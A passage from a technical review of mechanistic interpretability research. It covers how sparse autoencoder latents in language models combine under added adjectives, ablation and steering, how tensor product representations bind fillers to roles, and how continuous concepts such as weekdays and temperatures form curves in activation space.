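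Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, produced directions about as consistent as the SAE's atoms. But removing its refusal direction at Qwen's layer 13 raised the score to only 0.107, and allowing more directions didn't produce finer concepts. Increasing the SAE's latents from 16 to 128 raised the number of surviving atoms from 7 to 33. One atom described hacking in general at 16 latents, while at 64 there were separate atoms for malware, software vulnerabilities and denial-of-service attacks.

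The researchers therefore treat the number of latents as a choice of how finely to divide the vector, and don't claim that any one division is correct. They have no equivalent of the SSAE theorem, and language models produced all the descriptions and scores, with no human labels to check them against.

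## Whether the parts add up when they are combined

A latent that tracks one concept well may still behave unpredictably when that concept appears alongside others. One test compares the latents active for a phrase such as "yellow shovel" with those active for its parts. In language models, the two sets usually don't match. A second test removes or adds several latents at once and compares the change in the model's output with the sum of the changes each latent causes alone. In language models, these are often close.

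### Unions in artificial data

If a sparse code lists the properties of an input, adding a property should add latents without removing any. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, call this union consistency. They first tested it on artificial activation vectors made by adding known, nearly perpendicular directions, each present with probability 0.2. They trained ReLU SAEs on these vectors, then gave each SAE two features, first separately and then together.

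Suppose the first feature activates latents 1, 2 and 3, the second activates 4 and 5, and the two together activate 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. The combination activates four of the five expected latents, so its recall is 0.8. It also activates one unexpected latent, so its precision is 4/5, or 0.8. The Jaccard similarity, the number of shared latents divided by the number in either set, is 4/6, or 0.67. With 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions, all three scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The narrowest SAEs lost some expected latents but rarely activated unexpected ones.

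The scores were also high in 1,000 dimensions, provided the SAE was wide enough. But a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. About 1,000 of the 5,000 features are active at once, and by Garg and colleagues' formula, even the best decoding method would need roughly 1,600 dimensions to recover them. An SAE that activated the same latents for every input would get a perfect score. Bolik and colleagues warn about a version of this problem in very narrow SAEs.

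### Yellow shovels

For the test on real text, Bolik and colleagues chose 200 nouns and gave each up to five compatible adjectives. They compared the latents active at the noun in "This is a shovel." with those active at the same noun in "This is a yellow shovel." Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents became inactive, though they should have stayed active because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The first adjective caused the largest loss, and using all five raised the loss by about 20 percentage points compared with using one. The loss also tended to grow with depth, reaching about 50% in the later layers with a single adjective. The pattern was broadly similar in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

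A TopK SAE can't pass this test by construction. Suppose k is 3 and "shovel" activates latents for tools, gardens and metal with readings of 5, 3 and 2. If "yellow" adds a colour latent with a reading of 4, the metal latent loses its place among the top three, even though its reading is still 2. The exception is when some of the k largest readings are negative, which leaves places free. This explains part of the loss in GPT-2, whose SAEs were TopK, but not the loss in the other models, whose SAEs don't fix the number of active latents per input.

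The result would be easier to interpret with a control in which the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, common latents nearly always did, but rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, did so only 59% to 65% of the time. According to *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers 27 pretrained SAEs, even changes in punctuation systematically shift the activity of latents. Some of the loss that Bolik and colleagues measured is therefore probably ordinary instability, unrelated to combining concepts. Subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't show how much of the loss comes from combining concepts, because a paraphrase usually changes more words than one adjective does.

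Huang and colleagues also traced how latents disappear when text is paraphrased. A latent whose reading is only just among the k largest can drop out after a tiny change. Of the active latents nearest this cutoff, 94% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but cut the share of rare latents that stayed active from 65% to 50%, because the extra places went to latents with nearly equal readings. With k fixed, dictionary width made almost no difference. However, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that latents in wider SAEs were less reliable across seven types of SAE, so the cutoff may not be the only cause.

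### Why the noun's latents disappear

In the first of several checks on the lost latents, Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to activation vectors from earlier layers. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually at the noun. The network had apparently represented the property, then stopped representing it in that form at that position. The percentage is rough because the check relies on the SAE working at layers it was not trained on.

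For about 80% of the latents that had been active earlier, the encoder's reading at the noun was close to zero. A strongly negative reading would have suggested that some other component was suppressing the latent. Mistral was the main exception, with mostly negative readings.

Interference between overlapping atoms could also switch latents off. Bolik and colleagues estimated its effect by adding random mixtures of atoms to the activation vector for a bare noun. In Gemma, this produced comparable losses in some early and middle layers but didn't reproduce the rise with depth, so interference is probably only part of the cause.

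They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs use the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption, and still lost latents at about the same rate as the other SAEs. This argument is weaker than the other arguments, since the SAEs without this loss belonged to different models. Comparing both types on one model would be more informative.

No single explanation covers all the models. Many of the lost latents may also have switched off correctly. The noun in the bare phrase comes directly after "a", and a latent for that pattern, or for a noun not yet described, should become inactive when an adjective is added. Bolik and colleagues found that automatic descriptions were slightly less accurate for lost latents than for those that stayed active, but the difference was too small to show what the lost ones represent.

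### Comparison with human categories

People agree fairly well on which things are birds or furniture, and on which are typical examples (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). Bolik and colleagues used word lists from classic psychology studies to test whether overlap between sets of active latents matches these judgements better than the cosine similarity of whole activation vectors does. They grouped the words by each measure and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the scores at the best layer, with the best of the SAEs tested for each model:

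| Model | Activation vectors | Sets of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Sets of latents gave no consistent advantage, even though the table reports only their best result from up to six SAEs. For both measures, correlations with human judgements of typicality were mostly around zero. The sets still carry useful information. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets by the latents they share, they found coherent groups, such as reports from political conferences.

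### The additivity residual

The second kind of test measures how the latents affect the model's output. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, take one prompt and find its 16 most active latents at one layer. They remove the contributions of some of these latents from the activation vector and leave the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then they run the rest of the model and record one number, such as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

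The additivity residual measures how far this number departs from a sum of single effects. It is the share of the number's variance across subsets that is left unexplained by the best-fitting formula of the form "constant + effect of latent 1 if kept + effect of latent 2 if kept + ...". The residual is 0 if the effects add perfectly.

Suppose there are only two latents, A and B:

| Latents kept | Model's response | Best sum of single effects | Error |
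|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| A and B | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

In an example with two latents, keeping only A has an effect of 2, keeping only B has an effect of 1, and keeping both has an effect of 4, which is more than the separate effects added together. An additive fit gives A an effect of 2.5, the average of its effect without B (2) and with B (3), and gives B an effect of 1.5. The mean squared error of the fit is 0.0625 and the variance of the four responses (neither, A, B and both) is 2.1875. The residual is the error divided by the variance, or 0.029, so by this measure the latents are 97% additive. A small residual therefore means that effects averaged over many subsets add up well, but the effects of each latent in isolation may not predict the effect of the combination.

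With 16 latents there are 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt, fitted the formula to 256 of them, and calculated the residual on the other 128. They studied six tasks in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, for a total of 18 settings. The tasks included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and recalling a fact. At the main layer they chose for each model, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082.

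### Is the SAE responsible?

If everything after the chosen layer were linear, the effects would add perfectly for any way of dividing up the activation vector. Part of the near-additivity must therefore come from the later layers being close to linear. Halving the size of the removed contributions lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if the network is nearly linear over small changes. The residual was also usually smaller at deeper layers, which have less computation after them. For name copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24.

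To isolate the SAE's role, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that have the same total and span the same space. With three contributions δ1, δ2 and δ3, for example, one of the new pieces could be

−⅓·δ1 + ⅔·δ2 + ⅔·δ3

and the other two would follow the same pattern with the minus sign on δ2 or δ3. The three pieces add up to δ1 + δ2 + δ3, just as the originals do. The average size of the change from removing a random subset is also the same.

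The SAE's contributions had a lower median residual than these rotated ones in all 18 settings. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral (0.0218 against 0.1196) but almost zero for comparing numbers in the same model (0.0646 against 0.0656). This is good evidence that the atoms are better units for predicting effects than arbitrary directions in the same space. It doesn't show that they are the network's own features, since random mixtures are an easy standard to beat. Some of the rotated pieces also contain negative amounts of a latent, which never occur in an SAE's code, and the network may respond less regularly to these unusual vectors.

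### Adding pairs of latents

The formula can also include a term for each pair of latents, which applies only when both are kept. In the example, a term for A and B together removes the error. Adding terms for all 120 pairs of the sixteen latents improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings, and raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding 120 randomly chosen three-latent terms instead did worse than adding the pairs, so the number of terms alone doesn't explain the gain.

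Interactions between pairs of latents matter much more in steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 latents, each from a different layer, that earlier researchers had published for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They added the latents' atoms in 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. A model using only the latents' individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only 0.5874. Adding pair terms raised the correlation to 0.7790 and cut the unexplained variance to 39%.

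The improvement varied by subject. The pair terms helped greatly in chemistry but made the ranking worse in law, mathematics, economics and engineering. With only 100 questions per subject, one changed answer moves accuracy by a percentage point, so the responses are jagged and hard to fit.

Steering effects were less additive than removal effects, probably for several reasons. An addition at layer 12 changes the vectors that the additions at layers 14 to 30 act on. Accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another, while a difference in scores changes smoothly. The number of latents also matters. In a smaller run, the residual for steering rose from 0.26 with 6 latents to 0.79 with 20, while for removal in name copying it rose only from 0.021 to 0.032.

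### Additive effects on the wrong concepts

The effects of two latents can add up exactly even when neither latent is selective for one concept. Suppose latent A raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of a scientific subject by 1, while latent B raises them by 0.5 and 3. If steering with both raises them by 2.5 and 4, the effects are additive, but each latent still affects both concepts.

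Mueller and colleagues found that steering with one latent also moved unrelated concepts. In the same experiment, they steered with two latents at once and compared the change in a concept's log-odds with the sum of the changes from steering with each latent separately. The sum explained between 93% and 100% of the variation in the combined change for ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and SSAEs.

Besides selectivity, they measured independence, which is the effect of a concept's own latent on that concept divided by the total effect of the other concepts' latents on it. In the first version of their paper (December 2025), the averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.42, so the other latents together moved a typical concept two to five times as much as its own latent did. A few concepts scored above 0.7.

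In a linear network, the effects of any two directions add, even if the directions almost coincide. Additivity therefore doesn't imply that the latents act on separate subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they do. For the SSAEs, additivity may be nearly automatic, because the effects were measured with linear probes on the same layer that the SSAEs were trained on.

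### Countries and capitals

A more demanding test is whether combined interventions produce a specific new answer. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built groups of latents that stand for a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They ran prompts through Gemma 2 2B with an SAE at every layer and linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They discarded latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, then treated each set of linked latents as a component. For countries and translation, they kept only the latents that recurred across prompts, such as those about China's capital, currency and language.

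When the prompt asks for the capital of China, the model answers "Beijing". Removing the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component changes the answer to "Abuja". Replacing the capital component with the language component gives "Chinese", and making both replacements gives "English", Nigeria's official language. Deng and colleagues tried such swaps in three tasks and counted how often the model gave the intended answer:

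| Task | Swap the concept | Swap the relation | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, using one latent per component | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translation of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformation of verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, the double swap succeeded about as often as expected if the two swaps failed independently (0.96 × 0.93 = 0.89), so combining them seems to add almost no failures. Country components mostly begin in the first layer and relation components lie in the later half of the network, which may help keep them apart. Single latents did noticeably worse than whole components, which suggests that several latents carry each concept.

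The verb task shows the limits of this method. When Deng and colleagues swapped in the synonym, antonym or past-tense relation, the model almost never produced the corresponding word. Some answers mixed the old and new instructions. For example, when asked for the antonym of "break" and steered towards capitalising "include", the model produced "Exclude". Removing verb components also hurt performance on other tasks, whereas removing country components left it almost intact.

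The 90% figure shows that these components combine well, but it comes from ten countries and three relations. The researchers also selected the components partly by hand, looking for those that changed the answers in sensible ways. The prompts they extracted the components from already covered every country with every relation, so the experiment doesn't show that components work in combinations absent from those prompts.

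### How effects can add when sets do not

The union test adds an adjective to the input, so every layer recomputes its activation vector and the SAE selects its latents again. The additivity test by Ma and colleagues keeps the input fixed and removes the contributions of latents the SAE has already selected, so no latent can drop out because of a new selection.

Even if the vector for a phrase were exactly the sum of the vectors for its words, the latents active for the phrase might not be the union of those active for each word. Suppose "shovel" activates six latents with strengths of 8, 5, 3, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.05, and each latent has a threshold of 1. If adding the vector for "yellow" lowers every strength by 0.2, the last three fall below the threshold and half of the noun's latents turn off. But if the atoms are perpendicular, those three supplied only about 3.5% of the squared length of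 the noun's reconstruction, so later layers would receive nearly the same information about shovels.

This may well describe part of what happens in real models, because the lost-latent rate counts a barely active latent the same as a strong one, while Ma and colleagues study only the 16 strongest. Weighting the lost latents by their strength would show how much of the noun's contribution disappears. In some models, the vector for a whole phrase seems to be roughly the sum of the vectors for its parts. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports that in embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was.

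A combination may also contribute something beyond the sum of its parts. *PolySAE* (2026) allows for this by adding products of latents' strengths to the decoder. A product such as red × square is zero unless both latents are active, so it can supply what the sum of the two atoms leaves out. This changes how the SAE reconstructs a vector, but the network's later layers can still make the latents' effects interact.

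### Using several latents at once

The latents for a phrase do not always match the union of the latents for its words, so the latents for "shovel" are not a reliable way to detect shovels in longer phrases. Anyone using them for monitoring has to test them on the full phrases they need to detect, including the adjectives. Overlap between sets of latents is still a useful rough measure of similarity.

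Near-additivity is more helpful for explaining a single prompt. A few hundred runs with random subsets of latents can be used to estimate each latent's average effect, and these estimates predict fairly well which other subsets will preserve the model's behaviour. They apply to that prompt, layer and output, and can't be assumed to hold for another prompt, where a different set of latents is active.

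Additivity can also help cancel side effects. In the example with sentiment and science, steering with 1.09 times A and −0.36 times B would raise sentiment by 2 and leave science unchanged. This requires measuring the side effects first, and it works only if effects scale with steering strength as well as add.

It is safer to test larger combinations as a whole. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that traits became weaker as more steering vectors were added, and that with four traits, most methods produced no sign of them or even the opposite. Vectors can combine better when training accounts for the interactions between them. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), the vectors are ordinary mean differences, but jointly trained gates adjust how strongly each one applies in each context.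 The vectors then combined well across several languages and behaviours, and the model kept more of its general knowledge than with constant strengths.

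## Which part fills which role

A sum of features doesn't record order. If a network represents the list 2, 1, 7 by adding up one vector per digit, the list 7, 1, 2 gets the same vector. "The chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef" also have the same sum of word vectors, because they contain the same words. The earlier example of the red circle and blue square has the same problem.

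Language models store which part fills which role. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) gave three models sentences in several constructions, including passives and relative clauses, and trained linear probes to detect whether a person performed the action or received it. Probes on the residual stream were almost perfect, even for pairs of people absent from their training data. But a network could store the roles in two quite different ways, and a probe would succeed with either.

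### An atom for every pairing, or a rule

One remedy is a separate atom for every word in every position, such as chef-as-subject and actor-as-object. The activation vector is still a plain sum of features. For five verbs and 77 nouns that can each be subject or object, this takes 159 atoms. For 50,000 words and 100 grammatical positions, it would take five million.

Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), discussed the version of this scheme with one unit per pairing. He objected that it needs too many units, rigidly limits sequence length, and doesn't give similar sequences similar representations. I think the lack of similarity is the most serious problem because, as with separate codes for coloured shapes, nothing the network learns about chef-as-subject would carry over to chef-as-object.

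The other remedy is a rule that combines any content, called a filler, with any position, called a role. Each filler and each role has its own vector, so the rule also covers pairings that never occurred. The rule has to multiply the vectors rather than add them, because chef + subject + actor + object is the same sum whether the chef sees the actor or the actor sees the chef.

### Binding and unbinding

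Smolensky's rule is the tensor product representation. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector, which gives a grid of numbers called the outer product (written ⊗). The grids for all the pairings are then added up:

T = chef ⊗ subject + actor ⊗ object

Suppose the vectors are chef = (2, 1), actor = (1, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The grid for chef ⊗ subject has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the grid for actor ⊗ object has rows (1, 1) and (3, 3). Their sum has rows (3, 1) and (4, 3).

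To recover the subject, we need an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. In this example, that vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of T are 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which gives (2, 1), the vector for "chef". The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1).

| Sentence | Rows of T | Unbind subject | Unbind object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef will see the actor | (3, 1) and (4, 3) | (2, 1), chef | (1, 3), actor |
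| The actor will see the chef | (3, 2) and (4, 1) | (1, 3), actor | (2, 1), chef |

Adding the two filler vectors would have given (3, 4) for both sentences.

Exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which limits the number of roles to the dimension of the role vectors. With more roles, the readings interfere with each other, much as features in superposition do.

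A real activation vector is a list with no visible grid. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, therefore write T as one long list and allow an arbitrary linear transformation of it:

h = W·T + b

h is the activation vector, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Since W acts on each pairing separately, h is still a sum with one atom per pairing. The rule only adds that these atoms are related, because those for chef-as-subject and chef-as-object depend on the same "chef" vector.

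### Copying and reversing lists

Zhang and McCoy first tested the formula on small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. They trained three types of network to copy or reverse lists of six items drawn from a vocabulary of 20. In each network, an encoder compresses the list into one vector and a decoder produces the output from that vector. All six networks learned their tasks perfectly.

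Zhang and McCoy then froze each network and trained the formula to reproduce the encoder's vectors. They specified which item was in which position, and training adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. When they gave the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, it got the whole output right 99.97% of the time on average.

The formula explained 94% of the variance in the vectors on average. For one reversing network it explained only 83%, but the decoder still made no errors, so some of the variation in that network's vectors had no effect on its output.

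McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran similar tests with a control that gives every item the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum of fillers. This version failed on copying and reversing, as it should, but worked well for networks that sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

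### Sentences in six models

For language, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the chef will see the actor", built from five verbs and 77 occupations that could be subject or object. They tested three embedding models and three language models, and took the language models' vectors from the last layer at the full stop.

| Model | Type | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
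| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because nobody trained their full-stop vectors to summarise a sentence.

### Why one substitution gives one offset

If we replace the chef with the actor as subject and subtract the old vector from the new one, all the other pairings cancel, and so does b:

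h′ − h = W·((actor − chef) ⊗ subject)

This expression doesn't contain the verb or the object, so the offset is the same in every sentence. In the worked example, the substitution adds −1 and 2 to the first column of the grid, whatever the object is. The formula predicts both contrastive components and the additive analogies that researchers found in word embeddings.

Zhang and McCoy checked this with analogies between whole lists and sentences, and kept the items in the question among the possible answers, as Linzen's criticism requires. For the lists, the nearest vector was the right one 99.2% of the time. In ModernBERT, the offsets for the same change of subject in different sentences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.89. The offsets calculated from the formula had an average cosine of 0.94 with the real ones.

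They also used calculated offsets to change a model's answers. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should answer "actor". The standard way to find where it stores this information is activation patching, which replaces one activation vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt, such as one about a linguist. Applying the calculated offset instead had almost the same effect at every layer and token, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models. The correlation probably overstates the similarity, because neither edit has much effect at most tokens, but the average difference in effect was also tiny.

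### Probes and atoms without training

Unbinding is linear, so the formula also yields linear probes. To build a probe for the subject, Zhang and McCoy approximately invert W to get from h back to the grid, multiply by the subject's unbinding vector, and compare the result with every filler vector. These steps combine into a single matrix.

The constructed probes were nearly as good as trained ones in EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B, where they were right at least 98% of the time. They did somewhat worse in ModernBERT, identifying 90% of subjects compared with 99% for a trained probe. They also tended to fail where trained probes fail. In one reversing network, a trained probe identified the first item 59% of the time and a constructed one 57%. The decoder almost never got that item wrong, so a decoder can use information that a linear probe can't read reliably.

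In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found a similar relationship in a model trained on the board game Othello. They recovered its linear probes for the board state from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that binds the two.

An SAE's encoder also takes dot products, so the same steps give an encoder direction for each of the 159 pairings, such as "chef" as subject. Zhang and McCoy compared these constructed SAEs with TopK SAEs and with SAEs trained on labels for the pairings. The last column shows how often a latent was stronger on a sentence containing its pairing than on one without it, where 50% is chance:

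| SAE | Explained variance | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.97–0.99 | 73–98% |
| Trained with labels | 0.96–1.00 | 97–100% |
| Constructed from the formula | 0.92–0.99 | 95–100% |

The constructed latents track their pairings about as well as latents trained with labels. The TopK SAEs were trained without labels, so their lower scores are unsurprising.

For the language models, the constructed SAEs explain at least 98% of the variance, while the formula they come from explains only 64% to 74%. The formula treats each pairing as present or absent, but in an SAE the input can activate all 159 latents, each at any positive strength. The higher figure therefore shows that 159 directions cover most of the variation, not that three pairings per sentence account for it.

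### Testing for a rule

None of these results can distinguish a rule from a separate atom for every pairing. Zhang and McCoy's filler vectors for sentences have at least 128 entries, and there are only 82 words, so all 159 pairings can have linearly independent grids. W can turn independent grids into any atoms, related or not. The constant offset can't distinguish the two cases either. Smolensky (1990) pointed out in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that the strings ax, bx, ay and by can't have linearly independent vectors, however one represents the pairings. Changing a to b adds the same offset before x as before y, even if every pairing has its own arbitrary atom.

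The two remedies differ on pairings that are missing from the formula's training data. If the network's atoms are unrelated, nothing in that data shows what a missing atom looks like. Zhang and McCoy therefore trained the formula on sentences in which seven nouns never appeared as subject and seven others never as object. For the three embedding models, it explained an average of 95% of the variance in sentences with a withheld pairing, compared with 97% in other test sentences. This is good evidence that the atoms for a noun in different roles are related.

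A similar test on the lists gave an average substitution accuracy of 94%, but McCoy and colleagues use a stricter baseline for such tests. Their baseline is a guesser that knows which items are in the list but places the items from withheld pairings at random. The guess is always right when there is one such pairing, because only one position is left, and is right one time in six when there are three. If the digits were drawn at random, nearly 90% of Zhang and McCoy's test lists contain only one withheld pairing, so 94% is not impressive by this standard.

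McCoy and colleagues withheld several pairings at once. The formula stayed well above the baseline for nearly all the networks they tested, including seven language models reading lists and sentences. They also ran the test on artificial networks whose structure they knew. The formula generalised when they had built in a systematic rule and failed when they hadn't.

These tests withheld pairings from the formula, but the networks were trained normally, so the tests don't show that a network can handle a pairing absent from its training data. Networks are often bad at this. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. A network may learn related atoms for the pairings in its training data without learning a procedure that produces the right atom for a new pairing.

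### Hand-picked roles and leftover variance

Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles by hand, and all their sentences had the same form, with the subject as the second word and the object as the sixth. "Subject" in their formula could therefore equally mean "second word". McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences to separate the two. At the full stop, roles based on word order fitted better than grammatical roles. But when GPT-OSS had to transform sentences, such as into the passive, grammatical roles worked best. The right roles seem to depend on the task and on where in the network one looks, and the researcher has to guess them.

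The formula also assumes that one vector holds all the pairings. A transformer has a vector for every token, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* lists references between tokens as a separate way to bind. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models hold several entities at a single token, but that all except the newest struggle with tasks that seem to require several bindings at one token. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues could usually change a word by editing only the vectors at that word. But to move an adjective from the object to the subject, they also had to edit the vectors at later tokens. In 98% of cases, the model then answered as if the adjective had moved.

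The formula misses between 26% and 36% of the variance in language models. Zhang and McCoy's sentences differ in only three words, and the formula can assign any vector to each word in each position, so the missed variance must come from imperfect training or from combinations of words, like the interaction in the two-by-two example with colours and shapes. Imperfect training seems to account for some of it, at least in the embedding models. With the same settings and on ordinary test sentences, the formula explained 92% of the variance in the main experiment and 97% in the one with withheld nouns.

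The missing part may matter little for simple tasks. McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the variable part of the prompt with vectors from the formula at every layer. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

McCoy and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct varied sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors at the full stop. At the middle layer, it reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's vectors. They conclude that the real vectors follow the formula only approximately and that the decoder has learned to rely on the formula's structure. However, the formula receives the correct words and positions, so it can also restore information that the real vectors have partly lost.

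## Continuous concepts and the limits of separate features

Some concepts, such as temperature, vary continuously, and neighbouring values mean nearly the same thing. Language models often represent such concepts along a curve in activation space. Each atom in a standard SAE is a single direction, so the SAE has to combine several latents to represent the curve. Together, the latents can represent it accurately even when its shape can't be seen from any one of them.

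### Weeks, lines of text and temperatures

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each would split into parts that never occur together. A circle splits in neither way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

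To find such features, they grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

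*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to keep count of the characters in the current line. The average activation vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The count therefore doesn't lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicts it very well (R² = 0.985). Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use too much of the activation space.

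Removing these six dimensions substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for that count with the average for other counts, and the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. They also found attention heads that rotate the curve for the character count to line up, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line width, which makes the dot product between the two large when the line is nearly full.

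In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for age, temperature and colour at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours form a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it. To steer along the temperature curve, they sorted prompts into temperature ranges, averaged the activation vectors in each range, and moved one prompt's vector in small steps from each average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly, and colour names behaved similarly. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) moved along an age curve in Mistral-7B, which made "senior" more likely relative to "child".

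### The space between Monday and Tuesday

Smooth steering doesn't prove that the points between the averages represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the days of the week, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved the activation vector around it at constant speed. At layer 28, near the output, the model's predictions changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2 they changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and shifting abruptly between days. A late layer feeds almost directly into the prediction, so blending two vectors there blends their predictions, whether or not the blended vector occurs naturally.

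Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. One candidate was the time of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that "early" and "late" shift a day's vector towards its neighbours. The shifts were real but small, at most 6.3° for clock times, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's estimate of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction for time outside the circle's plane changed the estimate by one to two hours.

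Prompts that were uncertain about the day also didn't produce vectors in the gaps between days. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved from one day straight towards the centre of the circle as the odds evened out, instead of around it. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a day of the week, the surrounding text shifted the vectors for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

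This is good evidence that the weekday circle is seven points in a ring. The implications for other curves are less clear. Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Temperatures and character counts have real intermediate values. But the smooth sweeps through temperature and colour started at layer 19 of 32, and nobody has reported whether they stay smooth when started at layer 2.

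### The circle in numbers

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4° further round. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Two perpendicular coordinates describe every point exactly, but some of the coordinates are negative, and a standard SAE's strengths can't be. The SAE can avoid negative strengths by using four atoms that point right, left, up and down, or by using one atom per day.

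| Code | Strengths for Wednesday | Days on which each latent is active |
|---|---|---|
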